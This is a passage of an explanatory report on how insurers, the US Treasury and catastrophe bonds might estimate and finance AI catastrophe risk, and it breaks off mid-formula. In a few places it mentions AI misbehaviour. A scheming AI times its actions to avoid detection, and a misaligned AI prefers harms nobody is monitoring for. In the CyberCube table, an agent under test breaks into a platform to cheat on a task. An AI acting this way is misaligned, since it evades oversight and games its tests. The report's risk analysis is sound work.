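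The Treasury estimates that the form takes about 57 hours to complete. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Seeks Insurer Data on Terrorism Risk Program* reports an official estimate of 51,070 hours for the whole 2025 exercise, across about 1,015 respondents.

The form has no question about how likely the attack is. Insurers estimate only what they would lose if it happened, which is the part of a terrorism model with the best scientific support. These estimates are enough to judge whether an insurer could pay its claims and roughly how much the government would owe, but not to calculate a premium or an expected annual loss. The insurers had no part in estimating return periods for cyber attacks. The U.S. Treasury got those by running a separate computer model on simplified versions of the insurers' portfolios. For a ransomware worm that spreads through a common operating system, the model estimated insured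 losses of $3.3 billion for a 1-in-100 year and $49 billion for a 1-in-1,000 year.

### The proposal for an AI version

In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos. That August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) described the meeting in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* as an admission that nobody was ready. They proposed that the government run a yearly exercise for AI catastrophes, similar to the terrorism data call.

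According to the paper, the scenarios alone should be useful, because a detailed story shows officials where they could interrupt a disaster. RAND, for example, has already run war games about loss of control. But war games do not normally end with a systematic estimate of the damage, and insurers employ statisticians and actuaries who can make one. A company would probably not do this work for a competitor's benefit, so the government would have to require it. The paper's estimate that the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year appears to cover only government spending. If insurers' time costs $100 an hour, their 51,070 hours add about $5 million, which is still very little compared with the losses at stake.

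An AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, whereas the terrorism scenarios are mostly local. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit respond to this objection that the damage would often be of a kind insurers already know how to estimate. Their response works well for misuse and for the failure of a shared system. A week without electricity costs a factory the same whether or not the attackers had help from AI, and the Ashburn scenario would need few changes to describe an outage at an AI provider. The response works less well for loss of control. In the Ashburn scenario, the Treasury told insurers that all cloud services would be back within seven days, but nobody could responsibly specify a recovery time for an AI system that people were unable to stop.

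Another argument for copying terrorism insurance is that it looked hopeless in late 2001 and is now a thriving business. But the government has committed to paying 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible. The success of terrorism insurance is therefore evidence that this backstop works, and only weak evidence that underwriters have learned how often attacks happen.

An AI version would not have to include a backstop, and the existing backstop would be a poor fit. The Treasury can certify an event as terrorism only if somebody committed it to coerce the American public or influence the government, which rules out a faulty update and most crime for profit. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has told the Treasury that the terrorism programme doesn't suit even cyber risk. It wants a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk (FDD, 2026).

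In the August proposal, Carpenter and colleagues write that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI because underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible catastrophes. Underwriters can't do that on the Treasury's form, which doesn't ask how likely a scenario is. They would report a huge loss for a scenario that would cause one, even if the scenario were ridiculous. An AI version would have to ask about likelihood to have the effect the proposal describes.

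### The model behind the proposal

*Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), centers on that question. (Carson Ezell, the second author, is not the Barry Ezell who defended event trees.) It starts from the problem that analysts cannot assign a probability to a disaster they haven't thought of. The paper sorts all possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. A disaster moves from the third group to the second when somebody imagines it, and to the first when it happens. The model assumes that nobody forgets a disaster once it has been imagined or has happened, so disasters never move back.

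In each round, an agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story about one catastrophe. The story has to specify who does what and in what order, and a good one includes a step where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the paper's main AI example, a terrorist uses a chemistry model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway. The attack could have been prevented if a monitoring system had flagged the terrorist's conversation with the model and security services had then checked the laboratories.

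The agency then sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate how likely it is to happen in a given period and how much it would cost. Meanwhile, everyone keeps track of real events. The agency combines the estimates with the record of real events, publishes the story and the new total, and starts again with another story.

The calculation uses the compound Poisson model familiar from hurricane insurance, with λ for the rate of each type of event and ξ for its average loss. For observed events, both numbers come from the record, and for imagined events they come from the underwriters. The paper calls the total expected loss the "process-knowable risk estimate". Leaving aside small, gradual losses, which the model treats separately, it is

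E = Σ λξ (observed events) + Σ λξ (imagined events)

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does not speculate systematically. This analyst counts all the observed events but, on average, only a fraction π of the imagined risk. For each imagined type, the analyst's estimate therefore differs from E by (π − 1)λξ, which is negative whenever π is less than 1.

Suppose small AI incidents happen ten times a year and cost $10 million each, for a total of $100 million a year. The agency writes a story about a national blackout, and the underwriters give it a rate of 0.01 a year and a cost of $50 billion, which adds an expected $500 million a year. E is then $600 million. If π is 0.2, the other analyst adds only a fifth of the $500 million to the $100 million and gets $200 million, so the difference is −$400 million.

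The paper calls that difference a bias, but the difference is measured from E, not from the true total. Suppose the blackout's real rate is 0.001 a year, so it adds only $50 million a year and the true total is $150 million. Then the analyst who did not speculate is wrong by $50 million, and the one who did is wrong by $450 million.

More generally, if the underwriters put a scenario's expected annual loss at U and the true figure is L, the speculative estimate is closer to the truth only when

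L > (1 + π)U / 2

With π = 0.2, L must be more than 60% of U. Even to do better than an analyst who ignores the scenario completely (π = 0), the underwriters can overestimate it by no more than a factor of two, though they can underestimate it by any amount. An insurer might reasonably accept larger overestimates, because missing a disaster could bankrupt it, while overestimating one only loses it some business. But that is an argument for speculating out of caution, and the mathematics doesn't show that the estimate will be more accurate.

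The model excludes this difficulty by assumption. Carpenter and colleagues allow for underwriters' mistakes about the size of a loss, but they assume that the mistakes average zero and so make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. They also assume that the ordinary analyst can't estimate an imagined risk better than the underwriters can. Late in the paper they state that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. The blackout example is a counterexample if "better" means closer to the true loss.

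In the basic model, as in Cornell's, each kind of catastrophe has a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this could suit a scheming AI, which would avoid revealing when it was likely to act. But an event can be unpredictable without having a constant rate, and the danger from such an AI could grow each time its developer gave it more access. They acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new exploit, and say the model could be extended to cover this.

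### Whether underwriters can supply the probabilities

A factor of two is a strict standard for events that have never happened. Hurricane modellers' loss estimates can differ by that much, even with more than a century of storms to study.

Terrorism insurance prices also don't show that insurers know how likely attacks are. Many policies include terrorism cover at no extra charge, and terrorism premiums have stayed between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the covered lines, so they look more like a customary surcharge than the result of a calculation. Insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or $2.8 billion a year. Ignoring inflation, expenses and the government's share, that would pay for an attack as costly as September 11 about once every 21 years. That interval should not be read as the industry's estimate, partly because the government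 would bear much of a large loss.

Underwriters have a better basis for estimating some AI risks than others. They could estimate the rate of two-day outages at an AI provider from outages at similar services. For a blackout caused by criminals using AI, they could start with past attacks on power grids and ask experts how much AI would help the attackers. For loss of control, they would have no past claims or similar line of business to draw on, so their estimates would be little better than anyone else's.

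Detailed stories can also distort probability estimates. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland that year and the same suspension to follow. The second group gave a higher probability, about 0.47% against 0.14%, although the first scenario includes the second. Similarly, in a 1993 study of hypothetical flight insurance by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people offered an average of $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism and $12.03 for the same cover against death from any cause.

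Keeping writers and underwriters independent is supposed to protect against this, because underwriters have no stake in the story and can give even the gloomiest one a rate close to zero. Separation should remove the temptation to defend one's own scenario, but the story about Poland misled the forecasters in 1982 even though they hadn't written it. The safeguard works in *Dark Speculation* because the paper assumes that underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined calamity gets larger. It offers no evidence for this, and the opposite could easily be true, since larger calamities are usually rarer and give underwriters less evidence to work from. The paper also finds that anxious underwriters could push the estimate over a regulator's threshold, leading it to ban or delay an AI system without good reason.

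As a practical remedy, the agency could give some underwriters the full story and others only a short description of the same kind of disaster. If the first group gave higher probabilities, the agency would know that the details were inflating them.

The details of a scenario also make it unclear which events its rate should cover. Suppose radiological bombs explode in American cities at a rate of 0.001 a year, and that there are 50 possible cities, 1,000 street corners in each and 250 working days. If the resulting 12.5 million versions of the scenario are equally likely, each has a rate of 8 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, and with a loss of $20 billion it contributes $1.60 to the expected annual loss. All the versions together contribute $20 million. An underwriter who takes the scenario literally will report an expected loss of almost zero, while one who treats it as an example of a type has to decide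 how broad the type is. If two scenarios are examples of overlapping types, the agency will count some disasters twice when it adds them up. The Treasury avoids these problems because it only needs the size of the loss, which is easier to calculate for a precise address.

### The scenarios nobody has written

However many scenarios the agency writes, E leaves out every disaster that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues take this remainder as given and argue that it doesn't affect their comparison, because no analyst can see it. They also warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may come to underestimate it. The remainder matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know the total risk.

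The proposal's rule for when to stop has the same gap. The agency should keep adding stories as long as the next one is worth more than it costs to write and underwrite, but estimating that worth requires some idea of how bad the unimagined disasters are.

The 3/T rule covers disasters of every kind, including those nobody has listed. But its bound for generative AI, 0.75 catastrophes a year, is too high to be useful here, and the rule doesn't estimate how large the catastrophes would be.

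Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An agency could do the same with scenarios. Suppose two teams work separately, each writes 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found half of what the second team found, so it probably found about half of everything, which makes about 80 scenarios in total. The two lists together contain 60, leaving about 20 unwritten. This assumes all scenarios are equally easy to think of, but both teams will tend to miss the strange ones, so 20 is more like a minimum. The estimate also leaves out severity, and one of the missing scenarios could be worse than the other 79 combined.

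Real incidents would provide a better test. The agency could finalize its list in January and check at the end of the year how many serious AI incidents matched an entry on it. If 30 out of 100 matched nothing, the list would be missing about 30% of serious incidents, at least among the kinds common enough to count. A high percentage of misses would be a good reason to distrust the list, although the test could not prove that the list covered the catastrophes.

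An adaptive adversary makes the remainder harder to shrink. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI might prefer harmful actions that people have not imagined, because nobody will be watching for them. Defending against a written scenario could then move the danger to an unwritten one, just as guarding building A moved the attacker to building B. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, although their own procedure has the agency publish each one, and human attackers could read them too.

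Insurers can limit their losses from scenarios nobody has written down by capping what they pay, whatever the cause. The terrorism programme sets such a cap for the whole industry. Once insured losses from terrorism pass $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays anything more, and the victims bear the remaining losses.

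## Cyber catastrophe models and the failure of a shared AI system

Most of the insured losses in the Treasury's Ashburn scenario fall on cyber policies. Insurers estimate such losses with cyber catastrophe models, the best known of which come from CyberCube, Guidewire and Moody's (which owns the hurricane modeller RMS). These have the usual parts of a catastrophe model, but they use shared technology instead of geography to estimate which policyholders will have losses together. A hurricane that damages one hotel in Miami will probably damage the hotel next door, whereas a software fault can stop that hotel and a bank in Osaka because both run the same program, without affecting the hotel next door.

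### From a map of the coast to a map of suppliers

The event catalogue of a cyber model is a list of hypothetical attacks and breakdowns. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a September 2026 CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, divides such an event into four parts: the attacker, the methods, the impacts and the *single point of failure*, a technology that many firms depend on. An accident, such as a bad software update, has no attacker.

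For each event, the modeller works out which insured firms depend on the failed technology. Some depend on it indirectly, like a shop whose payment processor uses the failed cloud provider.

The modeller also has to estimate how far the failure spreads. A cloud outage reaches all the customers in a region at once, but malicious software can pass from firm to firm, and a small error in the estimated rate of spread can then greatly change the total number of infections. If each infected firm infects 0.9 others on average, one infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, counting the first. If the rate is 0.95, the total is 20. If it is above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable firms.

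The last big input is the length of the outage. Cyber policies that cover lost income usually have a waiting period, which CyberCube puts at 8 to 12 hours in most cases. A simple formula for what the insurer pays one firm is

payment = income lost per hour × (hours of outage − waiting period)

up to the policy's limit, and nothing if the outage is shorter than the waiting period. A firm that loses $50,000 an hour and has a 10-hour waiting period would get nothing for an 8-hour outage, $100,000 for a 12-hour outage and $700,000 for a 24-hour one. An error of a few hours in the modelled outage can therefore decide whether thousands of firms have a claim at all.

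Cyber modellers have only a few decades of incidents to fit their rates to, compared with a century of storms for hurricane modellers, and many of those incidents involved technology that firms no longer use. Weber, Scherer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Cyber Insurance*, a review for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that cyber losses do not come from a stationary process, because technology advances and people react to each other. They also list the links between firms among the hardest things to model.

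### A thousand firms with one supplier

The insurer in the earlier example covers 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure. If each failure costs the insurer $1 million, its average annual loss is $10 million, regardless of how the failures are linked.

If the firms fail independently, the annual number of failures has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Losses exceed $20 million in about one year in 670. If all the firms use the same AI model and fail exactly when it does, the insurer loses nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the other 1%.

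Most real portfolios are somewhere in between. The firms might use ten models, with 100 firms on each model and each model having its own 1% chance of failing. Or each firm might have a 0.9% chance of failing alone, plus a 0.1% chance that something they all share, such as a data centre, stops them all.

| How the 1,000 firms fail | Average loss | Standard deviation | 1-in-200 loss | Yearly chance of losing $1 billion |
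|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $3 million | $19 million | practically zero |
| All together, with one model | $10 million | $99 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| In ten groups of 100 | $10 million | $31 million | $100 million | practically zero |
| Mostly alone, rarely all together | $10 million | $31 million | $18 million | 0.1% |

The portfolios in the bottom two rows have the same average loss and standard deviation, and the average correlation between firms is about 0.1 in both, so an insurer that checked only those figures could not tell them apart. The bottom portfolio has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion, even though its 1-in-200 loss makes it look like the safest of the four. To detect that risk, the insurer needs to know which firms use which models and what those models depend on.

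### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The Casualty Actuarial Society explains that the update supplied 21 input fields where the customers' software expected 20. The mismatch crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. This accident is the best test so far of models that estimate what one supplier's failure would cost.

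Estimates appeared within weeks. Artemis' *Guy Carpenter says CrowdStrike is a “Kitty Cat”* collects most of them, including those of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, the cyber insurer Coalition, and Parametrix, which insures against cloud downtime. Fortune (2024) reports Parametrix's figure for the largest American companies, and the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives the rating agency Fitch's estimate.

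| Estimate by | Amount | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies, mostly uninsured |
| Guidewire | $1–3 billion | Economic losses |
| Fitch | about $5–9 billion | Insured, worldwide |
| CyberCube | $0.4–1.5 billion | Insured, standalone cyber policies worldwide |
| Parametrix | $0.54–1.08 billion | Insured |
| Guy Carpenter | $0.3–1 billion | Insured |
| Coalition | $0.27–0.96 billion | Insured, United States |

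Insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage were small partly because many firms recovered before their waiting periods ran out. Many policies also excluded or tightly limited cover for accidents at a supplier. The broker Guy Carpenter estimated in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

Later evidence favours the modellers over Fitch, but it is only rough. A year after the outage, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial effects had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). No final industry total seems to be public. A loss index run by the data company PERILS and a group of cyber insurers would have been the natural place for one, but it covered only malicious events until October 2024 (PERILS, 2024).

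The modellers' ranges overlap but are wide. Coalition warned that its figure was very sensitive to one doubtful assumption, probably the share of systems affected. Artemis quotes Coalition as saying that a lower share would reduce the estimate from $0.96 billion to $0.27 billion. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million and thought the lower end more likely. Actual losses will seldom fall outside a range whose top is fifteen times its bottom, so comparing them with the range is a weak test of the model.

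The outage had already happened, as with AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, so neither CyberCube nor Guy Carpenter needed to know how often such outages occur. CyberCube matched the outage to two kinds of scenario already in its catalogue, and Guy Carpenter adjusted the reach and severity of scenarios about similar technologies.

CyberCube, however, did publish a rate, putting the outage between a 1-in-2-year and a 1-in-6-year loss. It also noted that this could be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of explicit cyber insurance. Both can be true because the market used to be much smaller. Worldwide premiums were about $5 billion in 2018 and $15 billion in 2024, so the same outage would have cost insurers far less a few years earlier.

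The insurers' group behind the PERILS index has better data, but for a short period. *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* (Insurance Insider, 2023) reports that, according to the group, no cyber event since 2019 had cost American insurers more than $500 million. The chance of four years without such a loss would be about 14% if they happened every two years on average, and about 51% if they happened every six. The record is therefore weak evidence against the higher rate and almost no evidence about the lower one.

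The CrowdStrike outage is even weaker evidence about losses in the worst years. In CyberCube's model, the 1-in-200-year loss is 234% of premiums, or about $35 billion, which is 23 times the top of CyberCube's range of loss estimates for the outage.

Medium-sized events may eventually provide a better test of the vendors' estimates. Guy Carpenter calls these events "Kitty Cats" and had counted five by the time of its CrowdStrike estimate. It thinks several in one year could cost insurers as much as the single huge event they prepare for. S&P Global (2025) describes another, a ransomware attack on the supplier MUSE that disrupted services at many companies. If insurers published final totals for all such events, analysts could check the vendors' loss estimates within a few years, much as KCC does for hailstorms.

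### How far the vendors disagree

Guy Carpenter compared the three leading models in 2023. Insurance Insider ILS reports that their estimates of the 1-in-50 loss, the worldwide loss that insurers should expect to exceed about once in 50 years, ranged from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion. Their estimates of the 1-in-200 loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The highest estimate of the 1-in-50 loss is thus well above the lowest estimate of the 1-in-200 loss.

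CyberCube's results tended to be the highest and Moody's the lowest, according to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B*. The results differed partly because the vendors made different factual assumptions. CyberCube assumed that a ransomware attack would reach more firms, and all three vendors disagreed about how much a cloud outage would cost each company. The results also differed in scope, since CyberCube counted financial fraud as a large part of the cost of stolen data.

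At the 1-in-200 level, the cyber models differ by a factor of two, about the same as Florida's hurricane models. The similar spread does not show that the cyber models are equally good, because the hurricane modellers all fit their rates to the same long record. No recorded cyber loss comes close to the 1-in-200 level, so even perfect agreement among the cyber models would not show that they were right.

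All three vendors later updated their models. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) repeated the comparison and found that the results were not necessarily converging. The models can also be sensitive to poor data about the insured firms. Coalition cites tests by Gallagher Re in which missing names or unknown industries changed some models' results by between −55% and +35%.

### CyberCube's framework for AI losses

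In CyberCube's September 2026 report, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum try to extend this approach to AI. They find that AI fits into the existing cyber catalogue in two places, as a source of new methods for attackers and as a new single point of failure. But AI can also do harm with no attacker and no breakdown, for example by giving bad advice while working as designed, so they sort AI losses into six "event families".

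| Event family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The design of the AI breaks the law | Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books in its training data |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from an AI | Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | An AI makes a harmful decision itself | An OpenAI agent under test broke into the Hugging Face platform to cheat on a task |
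| AI physical perils | An AI's decision injures people or damages property | A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate it | One AI-assisted attacker broke into more than 600 network devices in at least 55 countries |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model, or something it depends on, fails or is withdrawn | The US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 |

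Supply chain and dependency failure is the family most like a hurricane, because one event can affect every user of a model. In the Fable 5 case, customers lost a working model because of a government order. A catalogue built around attacks and faults could miss such an event, and a policy that covers "system failure" might not pay for it.

Laux and colleagues distinguish failures of availability from failures of integrity, and the two need different calculations. Everyone notices when a model stops working, so the loss depends on how long the outage lasts. A model that gives wrong answers may go unnoticed for months. Suppose 1,000 lenders use a model that wrongly rejects five applicants a day at each lender, and each rejection eventually costs $2,000 in compensation. The fault would cost $10 million if the lenders discovered it after a day and $900 million if they discovered it after 90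 days. A modeller would therefore have to estimate the time to discovery, which outage logs don't contain.

Vendors also have trouble finding out who is exposed. They get much of their information about firms' technology by scanning the firms' networks from outside. According to Laux and colleagues, such a scan can establish that a company uses Claude but cannot easily determine what for. It also cannot show how widely staff use the AI, which other systems the AI can reach, or whether it assists employees or has replaced them. A scan may therefore fail to distinguish a company that drafts emails with Claude from one that approves insurance claims with it.

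Insurers can ask their customers, but the answers soon go out of date, and CyberCube expects even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete. It proposes observing companies frequently from the inside, with their consent. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, points out that some insurers are doing the opposite. A programme launched in Asia that same week relies on outside scans, with a promise that customers need not install anything.

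The report ends with a grid of the six families against eleven types of policy, from cyber to car liability. Insurers can mark each of the 66 squares as "covered", "excluded", or "silent or unclear". CyberCube left them all blank because the answers depend on each insurer's policy wording. As a result, nobody can yet add up what one AI failure would cost the industry. A faulty model could lead to claims under cyber, professional liability and directors' policies at the same time, and an insurer that sells all three may not have priced the risk into any of them.

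The report's subtitle mentions a framework for "quantifying" AI risk, but the report contains no probabilities or modelled losses. As of December 2026, no other vendor appears to have published yearly probabilities for AI events either. Vendors could adapt their cloud scenarios to estimate the cost of an outage at an AI provider, but not how often such outages would occur.

### How much loss private capital can carry

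Dependence also makes insurance more expensive. Suppose the insurer of 1,000 firms has to hold enough money to pay its 1-in-200 loss, and its investors want 8% a year on that money. The average loss is $10 million a year, or $10,000 per firm, whether the firms fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, the insurer has to hold $19 million, which costs $1.5 million a year, so it has to charge each firm about $11,500 to cover that and the average loss. If they all fail together, it has to hold $1 billion, which costs $80 million a year, and the price rises to $90,000 per firm.

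A large reinsurer can back AI cover with the same capital it holds against Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, because those are unlikely to happen in the same year as an AI failure. But selling AI cover in more countries does little to spread its risk if firms in all of them use the same AI model.

In a September 2026 study (summarised in Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*), the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics used a language model to classify the risks that 91 of the largest American companies disclosed in their annual filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI and new technology rose from 40% in 2019 to 69% in 2026, and 98% now mention cyber attacks. Three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, so one outage could bring claims from otherwise unrelated customers under several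 kinds of policy.

The study concludes that extreme cyber accumulation "by definition" exceeds what the private sector can bear, and recommends sharing the losses among governments, insurers and investors. The phrase "by definition" doesn't establish where that limit is. The filings show which risks companies worry about, or which ones their lawyers want them to mention, but they cannot show how large a loss would be. Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on the largest losses, but the gap in private capacity is real. The Geneva Association counted about $800 million of cyber risk that insurers had passed to investors through bonds and similar deals by September 2024, between 2% and 5% of the vendors' 1-in-200 loss estimates.

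### Bonds that pay after an AI catastrophe

A catastrophe bond lets investors act as insurers. They pay money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets for a few years. The sponsor, usually an insurer, pays them a yearly *coupon*, much like a premium. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, some or all of the money goes to the sponsor. Otherwise the investors get their money back at the end. Because the money is already set aside, the sponsor doesn't have to worry that the investors will be unable to pay.

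In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose such bonds for AI. AI developers would sponsor the bonds, and the money would pay for harm their systems caused. The coupon each developer paid would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

Investors need an estimate of their average loss to judge a coupon. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the bond's value a year. To compensate investors for a new and uncertain risk, they add four to six times that amount, or 8% to 12%, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would pay the coupons on bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million.

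No model supports the assumed 2%, and the experience so far can do little to correct it. Suppose investors think the yearly chance of losing everything is either 2% or 20%, and initially consider the two equally likely. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.98⁴, or 92%, at the lower figure and 0.8⁴, or 41%, at the higher one. After four such years, investors should therefore give the lower figure a weight of 69% and the higher one 31%, which makes their expected loss about 7.5% a year. A coupon of 12% is six times the assumed loss of 2%, but only 1.6 times this one. The coupon may therefore be little more than fair compensation for the chance that the 2% is wrong.

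The contract also has to define the catastrophe, and existing cyber bonds do this in three ways. The insurer Beazley's bonds pay according to its own losses. A Swiss Re bond pays according to the industry's losses on the PERILS index. A $13.75 million bond from Hannover Re is *parametric*, meaning it pays when a measurement, here the length of an outage at major American cloud regions, passes a set level.

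A bond tied to the PERILS index could not have paid for the CrowdStrike outage, however large the losses, because the index's definition of an event then left out accidents. The index is also slow. PERILS releases its first estimate up to six months after an event ends and may revise it for three years.

Each kind of trigger is harder to write for AI. An index of AI losses would require insurers to agree on which losses AI caused, and Allianz's claims records show that they often can't tell. Reti and Weil consider paying after a court decision, which would be accurate but could take years. They also suggest a parametric trigger, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources by itself. But the developer may be the only one able to measure that, and it would also receive the payout. An outage at an AI provider would be a much easier trigger to use, since outsiders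 can time it and Hannover Re's bond already provides a model.

*AI risk bonds* are a related idea in which each developer defines which AI disasters its bonds cover before selling them. Investors who find the definition vague can demand a higher return or refuse to buy. This avoids having to agree on one list of disasters, but investors would struggle to compare developers whose bonds covered different ones.

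The effect on safety would probably be small at first. The difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon on $100 million of bonds is $4 million a year, while Reti and Weil say that leading developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Bonds worth $500 million would have covered only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, so they could pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. If people lost control of AI, there might be no working financial system through which to pay anyone.

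### What a bond's price could reveal

Supporters of these bonds hope that the price will tell everyone how dangerous AI is. In the economic theory behind AI risk bonds, an investor chooses between a safe asset that returns r and a bond that returns R, or nothing if the catastrophe happens. If the investor thinks the catastrophe has probability p, the two choices are equally attractive when

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR))

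Here a measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and r and R include the original dollar. If a is 1 and the safe asset returns 1.04, an investor wants the bond to return about 1.08 if they think p is 2%, and 1.20 if they think it is 7.5%. A reader who knew a could calculate p from the price, but p is only what the investor believes. If the investor took p from a vendor's model or an auditor's rating, the price just reflects that model or rating.

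Nobody knows the value of *a* either, and other factors also affect the price. A 12% coupon could be six times an expected loss of 2% or three times an expected loss of 4%.

The market for cyber reinsurance, which covers many of the same losses as cyber bonds, shows how misleading this can be. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports that prices fell by 32% at the January 2026 renewals, the steepest drop on record. They fell mainly because reinsurers had made good profits and had more capital than they could use. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports a fourth year of falling cyber insurance rates while the threats keep changing. If a 12% coupon fell by 32%, to about 8.2%, someone who assumed that investors always charge six times the expected loss would conclude that the risk had fallen from 2% to 1.4%. But the coupon may have fallen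 only because investors had more money to place, which can shrink the charge for model uncertainty even if the models have not improved.

Prices in a small market may also be slow to react. Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage* found that cyber bond prices had not moved by the first working day after the outage. Investors may have judged correctly that the bonds were safe, but Artemis could not rule out that the people who compiled Friday's price sheets hadn't yet heard about the outage. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought AI bonds at plausible prices, this would indicate that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that the definition was unclear, or that investors with a lot of technology shares did not want a bond that would fail just as those shares fell.

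Comparisons between bonds would be more informative. If two developers sold bonds with the same definition and end date, a glut of capital would lower both coupons, and the remaining difference would mostly reflect what investors thought of the developers. Investors might know something the safety index missed, perhaps from talking to former employees. Analysts could test this by recording whether the gap between the two prices changed before the index did, and whether the developer that investors considered riskier went on to have more incidents.

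## Scoring and combining expert judgement

Several estimates in the earlier sections depended on numbers that could not be calculated from data. Geologists chose the weights in logic trees, former intelligence officials estimated how often terrorists would attack, and the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds assumed an expected loss of 2% a year. An analyst who asks ten experts for such a number will probably get ten different answers. *Structured expert judgement* is a fixed procedure for collecting probability estimates from experts and combining them. The best-known procedures differ in how much the experts talk to each other and in whether the analyst tests them first.

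### Panels that nobody scores

In the 1980s, two groups calculated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and got very different results for the same sites. One group's mean estimate depended heavily on a single expert's view of ground shaking. American regulators and power companies then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, which published a procedure in 1997 that nuclear projects still use.

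In a SSHAC study, scientists called proponents argue for their own models at a series of workshops, and evaluators question them. The evaluators then build a logic tree. They have to set aside their favourite models and choose branches and weights that represent the whole range of views an informed specialist could defend. A review panel follows the work and can object if the evaluators leave out a credible model. The Yucca Mountain study used this approach and gave its experts equal weight, which is why one of them had so much influence on the mean.

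SSHAC makes it harder to ignore a rival model. But nobody compares the evaluators' probabilities with known answers, and if specialists share a mistake, every defensible view can be wrong. In the 1990s, for example, a seismologist could have cited the 1980 rule about trenches as a respectable reason to exclude a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku.

Researchers in Australia developed a quicker procedure called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and makes a private estimate. The experts then see each other's estimates without names and discuss the differences with a facilitator, often discovering that they had understood the question differently. They don't have to agree, and each makes a second private estimate afterward. The analyst usually averages these second estimates with equal weights.

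The Australian Department of Defence tried the IDEA protocol, together with the scoring method described next, to assess equipment reliability. The average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. Discussion and averaging both improved calibration, but the extent of the experts' overconfidence was clear only because they were tested on questions with known answers.

### Cooke's scoring method

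In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method, now called the classical model, that makes such a test part of every study. Experts answer both the *target questions*, which the analyst cares about, and *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Their results on the seed questions determine how much weight their answers to the target questions get.

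The following procedure comes from Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, an even chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities

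p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Suppose expert A answers 20 seed questions. If A is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values should fall in the four intervals. In fact 4, 6, 5 and 5 do, so nine true values fall outside A's 90% ranges instead of the expected two. The observed shares are s = (0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.25). Cooke measures how far they are from p with

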